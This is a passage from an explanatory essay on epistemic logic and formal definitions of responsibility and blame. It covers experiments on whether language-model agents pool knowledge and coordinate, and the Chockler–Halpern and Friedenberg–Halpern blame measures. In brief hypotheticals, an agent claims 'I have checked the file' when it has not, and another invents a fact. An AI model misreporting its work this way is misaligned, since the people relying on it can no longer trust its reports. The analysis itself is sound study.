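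A silent lane may still contain a vehicle, because the proof allows for transmitters that break down permanently or lose individual messages, and it treats older vehicles without a radio in the same way. The model assumes that receivers always work and that all the vehicles at the front are within range of one another, so a broadcast reaches either all of them or none. The vehicles therefore avoid the generals' problem of not knowing whether a message arrived. The model also assumes that vehicles share a clock, do not break down, and all follow the protocol. Alpturer and colleagues left the problem of drivers who cheat to get across sooner for later work. They proved their results but did not test them in simulations or on the road.

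### Do language-model agents pool what they know?

The vehicles exchange messages with exact meanings, and each follows a known rule, whereas agents built on large language models mostly exchange ordinary prose, and nobody can write down a simple rule for what they will do. Researchers other than Halpern have since tested how such agents handle one another's knowledge.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, cite Halpern's textbook as one source of their question of whether groups can use their distributed knowledge. In one of their 65 tasks, four agents choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. The facts they all share make North Hill look worst. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that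 a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts show that North Hill is the right choice, though no agent can tell this alone.

Across 15 models, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion. To find the cause, Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1, and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could therefore draw the right conclusion from the facts, but did not share those facts on their own.

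Li and colleagues had not told the agents that their information differed, and they think the agents failed to recognise this, but that is only part of the explanation. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents about the difference raised their accuracy from about 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Agents who had all the facts from the start scored 73%. A short procedure helped more than either instruction. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and after two rounds the agents summed up and voted. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 got 80% of the 18 tasks right.

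These figures do not measure how often ordinary teams of agents fail. Most of the tasks come from an automatic process that kept only those GPT-4.1 agents rarely solved before discussion, and the newest models tested date from 2025. People also find such tasks hard. On the same three tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for individuals who had all the facts. *Consilience* (August 2026) still described existing methods for language-model agents as partial solutions.

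### Do they separate knowledge from belief?

An agent that tracks what others believe must be able to record beliefs it considers false. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested models for this ability with questions such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but models were more likely to answer "no" when X was false.

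Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the test on 10 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was higher for false claims. The models often checked whether the claim was true instead of answering the question. An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", while an instruction to check them lowered it to 37.2%. So these models could mostly tell belief from truth. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

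### Do they reach anything like common knowledge?

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had pairs of agents try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each agent had a profession, and the list contained one word for each profession, one loosely connected with both, and one unrelated to either. For a pilot and a nurse, the words might be "cockpit", "syringe", "uniform" and "house". The instructions made it common knowledge who knew whose profession.

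If both know both professions, "uniform" is the natural choice. If the pilot knows the other is a nurse, but the nurse knows nothing about the pilot, both should choose "syringe". If neither knows the other's profession, only "house" makes sense. Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other models, which were smaller, chose as expected only 20–30% of the time when one agent knew more than the other. When neither knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty unless prompted to consider what the other agent knew. A common error was to treat private knowledge as if both agents had it.

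In this game the agents had a common vocabulary to guide them, but Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which nothing favours one convention over another. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, or remove a wall, at a penalty of 5, so that Bob sees the animal himself. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. (Each can also end the game for a small reward.) Removing the wall guarantees them 5. Relying on the light gives them a higher average only if they are more than 75% likely to use the same code.

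In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean "cat", GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each argued that its own code was the usual or natural one. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy. Otherwise it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not know which animal it was. Some smaller models, such as Qwen3-14B, found the safe solution. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

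Other experiments are more encouraging. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that more than 20 models could often coordinate at least as well as people without communicating, though they failed when coordinating required numerical common sense or cultural knowledge. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of one model tend to succeed when they have to act alike but fail when they have to act differently. The bridge problem is of the second kind, because two identical programs cannot decide which goes first unless something like the vehicles' ranking distinguishes them.

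None of this directly measures whether a group of agents can build up common knowledge by talking. *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper by Song and colleagues in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), proposes such an experiment but gives only expected results. Agents search for a key and must unlock a door simultaneously, and everyone can read all the messages. The group counts as having approximate common knowledge if its members agree about the fact and about one another's beliefs, acknowledge this to each other, and do not change their minds for three turns. That corresponds to only two levels of "everyone knows", and the muddy children puzzle can require many more. The shared transcript may matter more than the acknowledgements, because if all the agents read it at the same time, and they all know this, it works like the father's public announcement in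 that puzzle.

### Which assumptions carry over

Halpern's definition of knowledge depends on the agent's local information and the set of possible runs. A language-model agent's local information is fairly easy to identify because it is largely the text the model receives. The set of runs is much harder to specify because the agent can produce almost any text and may use tools that change the outside world. A designer can easily leave out runs that matter and so credit the agent with knowledge it doesn't have.

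*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists three ways LLM agents differ from the processes in classical theories of coordination. The agents' output is partly random, their messages have no guaranteed format, and the meaning of a message can drift as agents pass it on.

An agent that decides partly by chance still needs knowledge to meet a strict guarantee. Suppose it may delete a file only if a backup exists. If it might delete the file in a state where, for all it knows, there is no backup, then in some run it deletes the only copy. Messages whose meaning drifts are a bigger problem than randomness. The sender of the bit learns something from an acknowledgement only because the receiver never sends one without having the bit. If an agent sometimes writes "I have checked the file" when it has not, a reader cannot know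 from the message that the file has been checked, though the message may still be good evidence.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose specifying the agents separately from the rules for who communicates with whom, who decides and how the answers are combined. They compared five such arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on 100 prediction-market questions. Three of their five predictions about the pattern of errors were correct, but no difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

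Classical models also often assume that the agents know one another's strategies. If every run in the system follows a given protocol, it is common knowledge that the agents follow it. The vehicle in lane 3 relies on this when it goes ahead, expecting the vehicle in lane 2 to wait. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) make the assumption explicit with a model that specifies who knows whose strategy, who knows that they know it, and so on. They illustrate it with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. If Bob knows Alice's strategy, he can learn something from her move. In the situation they analyse, Alice can make the move safely only if she knows that Bob knows her strategy. They also prove that agents who must all agree on one of two values need common knowledge of their strategies.

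Agents from different developers do not start with this knowledge, but their developers can supply some of it. Hayler and colleagues gave the agents in the cat-and-dog game a shared written statement of general principles for coordination. The agents then consistently removed the wall and earned the guaranteed 5. It was enough that both agents stopped assuming the light had a meaning, so the statement did not have to give it one.

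Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, propose keeping the record of who knows what outside the language model. The model suggests an action, and a separate program, the Guard, checks it against that record and allows or blocks it. In their example, each agent starts with one secret, and two agents share all the secrets they have whenever one calls the other. The model suggests that Alice call Bob, on the condition that she does not yet know his secret. The Guard allows the call, and the record then shows that she knows it. If the model suggests the same call again, the Guard blocks it.

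This enforces Moses's principle from outside, because an action goes ahead only if its conditions hold according to the record. Nasiri and colleagues prove that putting numerical weights on an agent's uncertainty about which calls have taken place changes none of the Guard's decisions about knowledge, as long as every possible history has a weight above zero. In their model, knowing p means giving it probability one, so p must be true in every history that the agent cannot rule out, as in Halpern's definition. But the proofs apply only to the exchange of secrets by call, and Nasiri and colleagues report no tests of a working system. The design also allows for free-form messages and announcements, but it does not yet define what these would mean or how they would change the record.

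## How blame depends on what an agent believed

Most people would blame an agent less for deleting the only copy of a file if it had good reason to think there was a backup, even though the damage is the same. Halpern and several co-authors tried to make this kind of judgment exact, with definitions that separate an act's part in causing an outcome from what the agent believed when it acted.

### Causes and responsibility

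The definitions use *causal models*, which Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable from the others. Factors outside the model fix the starting values, which together form the *context*. One can work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently by replacing the equation for that act with the different choice and solving the equations again.

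In an eleven-person vote, Mr. B needs at least six votes to win. If he wins 6–5, changing any one of his six votes would change the result, so each of them is a cause of his victory. If he wins 11–0, changing one vote wouldn't change the result, but it would be odd to say that no vote caused the victory. Halpern and Pearl therefore count an act as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after certain other changes. If five of the other voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for Mr. B would have been decisive. Further conditions keep the definition from counting too many things as causes. For example, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, her throw is a cause of its breaking and his is not.

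Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the number of changes into a measure:

An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

Each voter's responsibility is therefore 1 after a 6–5 vote, 1/6 after an 11–0 vote and 1/501 after a 1001–0 vote. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which people allocated responsibility in qualitatively the same way. However, the measure is coarse. It assigns responsibility 1 both to a lone voter who decides an election 1–0 and to each of the hundred who win one 100–99, though the hundred may feel that they share the responsibility.

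### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knew them. To define blame, Chockler and Halpern add an *epistemic state*: the situations the agent considers possible, each consisting of a causal model and a context, with a probability for each. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect its act to have:

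degree of blame = the sum, over all these situations, of (probability of the situation) × (the act's degree of responsibility in it)

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the rest have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks has responsibility 1 but blame 0, and one who was wrongly certain that he had the live bullets has responsibility 0 but blame 1.

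Like Halpern's definition of knowledge, K_i, an epistemic state ranges over the situations that an agent considers possible, but it adds probabilities and causal models. A causal model determines what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, whereas a run records only what did happen. Unlike K_i, an epistemic state can leave out the actual situation, as the mistaken marksman's does. A definition of blame has to allow for this because people often do harm through false beliefs.

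The definition works with any epistemic state, so someone has to choose which one to use. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the patient dies of a side effect.

- The doctor had never heard of the side effect. Relative to what he actually believed, his degree of blame is 0.
- The medical literature describes the side effect, so a lawyer may argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what he would then have believed, his degree of blame is high.
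- After the death, the doctor will probably think it likelier that the drug can kill. Relative to this later state, his blame is also higher than it was at first.

Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have treated each of these states as relevant.

In their other example, a farmer's insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying. The farmer's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

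### Alternatives, costs and intentions

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out the agent's alternatives and intentions, though they thought that moral judgments need both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added them. Their *degree of blameworthiness* compares the agent's act, a, with an alternative, a′:

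δ = (probability of the outcome if the agent does a) − (probability if it does a′), or 0 if this is negative

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is how much more a′ would have cost the agent than a, or 0 if it would have cost no more. The number N must be larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N gives costs less weight. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value obtained for any alternative.

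Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If pulling the lever costs nothing, an agent that does nothing has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. Now suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Then δ is 1, but if N is only slightly more than the cost of dying, Bob's blameworthiness is close to 0.

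Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat moral responsibility as a combination of causation, blameworthiness and intention. They test for intention by asking whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose an agent diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. The agent intends to save the five, because it would have had no reason to divert the trolley if they were going to survive anyway. It does not intend the man's death, because it would still have had a reason to divert the trolley if he were going to die anyway.

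Whether the agent intends a death can depend on how one models the case. In one variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. The agent intends the collision but not the death if the model has separate variables for them, and intends the death if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accepted this dependence on the model. They did not propose a rule for combining intention with blameworthiness.

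### A hundred fishermen

Their formula takes everyone else's behaviour as given, which is a problem when many agents cause harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) describes 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die.

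One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine of the others overfish. Even if he thinks each of them has, independently, only a 20% chance of overfishing, his own overfishing raises the chance of disaster by about 0.0017. If all hundred fishermen believe this, their degrees of blameworthiness total at most 0.17. If each is certain that the others will overfish, the total is 0. One can't object that they should have believed something else, because they were right about what would happen.

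The 2004 definition of blame gives a different answer. If each of the 100 fishermen is certain that all the others will overfish, 90 others would have to stop before his own choice mattered, so his degree of blame is 1/91. Each fisherman's degree of blame is small, but together they add up to about 1.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought the older definition might help divide blame within a group, but it doesn't account for how hard it would have been for the fishermen to agree on a limit.

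Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, makes a similar objection with a firing squad. If each member is certain that the others will shoot, nobody is responsible under the 2018 test, which Beckers considers unacceptable. He uses a different definition of causation and adds a tie-breaker. An agent is responsible for not choosing an alternative that would have left the outcome just as likely but made the agent's own act less likely to cause it. Under this rule, a marksman who could have held his fire is responsible.

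Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had accepted the opposite verdict in a similar case. They thought it reasonable that someone who votes for a candidate has blameworthiness 0 for his victory if an army is certain to install him whatever the vote. They added that nobody can reasonably be certain of this, so the voter's blameworthiness will actually be above 0. This is little help with the fishermen, whose blameworthiness of 0.0017 is also above 0.

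### Blaming the group and dividing the blame

Friedenberg and Halpern start with the group instead. The fishermen might have installed sensors, imposed fines or lobbied for a legal limit. A full model of all such possibilities would be too complicated, so the definition includes only their results. Each way of coordinating leads to a new set of probabilities and has a cost, which covers both arranging the coordination and what the members then do. The formula has the same form as before:

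group blame = (fall in the probability of the outcome if the group coordinates) × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N

Again, one uses whichever way of coordinating gives the highest value. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating would be very difficult, so the group's blame is close to 0. If a cheap system of fines would have saved the fish, the group's blame is close to 1. Whether the fishermen would have wanted such a system doesn't affect the group's blame.

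To divide the blame, Friedenberg and Halpern use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation. Imagine the members joining the group one at a time, in random order. The group's blame can rise as each one joins, because a larger group could have done more. An agent's share is the average rise when it joins, over all possible orders. For n agents, this is

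share = the sum, over all groups S that contain the agent, of [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × (blame of S − blame of S without the agent)

where s is the number of agents in S. By a theorem of H. P. Young, this is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- The shares add up to the blame of the whole group (*efficiency*).
- Renaming the agents does not change their shares (*symmetry*).
- If an agent adds at least as much blame to every group in one scenario as in another, its share is at least as large in that scenario (*strong monotonicity*).

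If the fishermen are all alike and their group blame is 0.9, each gets 0.009.

Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a seven-member committee voting on a bill. The bill needs four yes votes to pass, but five members, including agent 1, vote no. She had believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, which gave the bill a 0.544 chance of passing even if she voted no. She also believed that any n members could apply social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, to raise everyone else's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. At an additional cost of 2,000, a group that included her could have got her to vote yes.

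If all seven had applied pressure, the other six would each have had a 95% chance of voting yes, and the bill's chance of passing would have risen by 0.453 to 0.998. The cost would have been 700. The paper gives no value for N, but N = 5,000 reproduces its figures. With that value, the cost factor is (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.86, and the group's blame is 0.453 × 0.86 = 0.390.

Since the other six are interchangeable in agent 1's eyes, her share is the average of her contributions to groups of each size:

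| Size of group including agent 1 | Blame with her | Blame without her | Her contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 0.101 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.328 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.387 | 0.368 | 0.020 |
| 7 | 0.390 | 0.387 | 0.003 |

The contributions, calculated from unrounded figures, average 0.073. Acting alone, agent 1 would have done best to apply pressure and change her vote. In groups of three or more, changing her vote would not have been worth 2,000, so she contributes only a little more pressure.

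If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blame would have been 0.120. If she had thought the others were only 40% likely to vote yes, it would have been 0.125, because pressuring them would then have made more difference. Even a member with agent 1's beliefs who voted yes has a blame of 0.022, since she could have pressured the others.

### What the numbers depend on

Friedenberg and Halpern assess each committee member by her own beliefs, so the members' degrees of blame are not shares of a single total. The group's blame is 0.390 relative to agent 1's beliefs, but 0.560 relative to those of the member who thought the others 40% likely to vote yes. The members' degrees of blame add up to the group's only if the same epistemic state is used for everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern thought it unclear what a group's own epistemic state would be, but they allowed using society's view of what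 a reasonable agent would believe. Under that standard, a drunk driver does not escape blame just because he felt safe to drive. But someone has to decide what is reasonable, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expected people to disagree about that.

The costs are no easier to settle. If N were 50,000 instead of 5,000, the committee's blame would rise from 0.390 to 0.447, and agent 1's would double to 0.148. Friedenberg and Halpern also give no method for estimating what coordination would have cost. Their definition treats coordination only as a cost and does not mention common knowledge, so it is an inference to say that a group should be excused if it could not have obtained common knowledge. That excuse is also weak under this definition, which compares probabilities, because even the two generals could make a joint attack very likely without common knowledge.

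The philosopher D. E. Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility cannot always be divided. A stew may be delicious because of how its flavours combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite share of the taste. Similarly, a group may be to blame even though no member has a definite share of the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern recognised that Cooper would reject the efficiency condition. If he is right, the Shapley value sometimes assigns precise shares of blame where no definite shares exist. The definition of group blame would still hold, because it does not depend on whether or how the blame is divided among the members.

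### Autonomous agents

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wrote that AI agents such as driverless cars, nursing-home robots and software assistants would clearly need "some means for evaluating moral responsibility". They expected such agents to rely mostly on blameworthiness, because an agent can work it out before acting, whereas causation depends on what happens afterwards. But they acknowledged that agents do not start with complete probabilities and utilities, that constructing them takes a lot of computation, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule.

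Friedenberg and Halpern thought their definitions might guide judgments about accidents involving self-driving cars, though they considered blameworthiness only one part of moral responsibility. They allowed each agent a single action and left sequences of actions for later work. This seriously restricts how well the definitions apply to agents built on language models, which typically take many steps and respond to one another.

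Later researchers have often divided responsibility without considering beliefs. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also uses the Shapley value, but with the actual probabilities. In its example, two vehicles approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with 0.6. The first vehicle's responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to prevent the crash. These figures would be the same if the first vehicle had no way of knowing there was ice.

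Work on failures among language-model agents has a similar gap. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and tested automatic methods for finding the agent and step responsible. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, identifies the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through, the benchmark attributes the failure to the second. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, both have responsibility 1 if either could have prevented the failure by acting differently. Their degrees of blame would depend on what each had reason to believe, so a checker with good reason to trust the invented fact might deserve very little blame.
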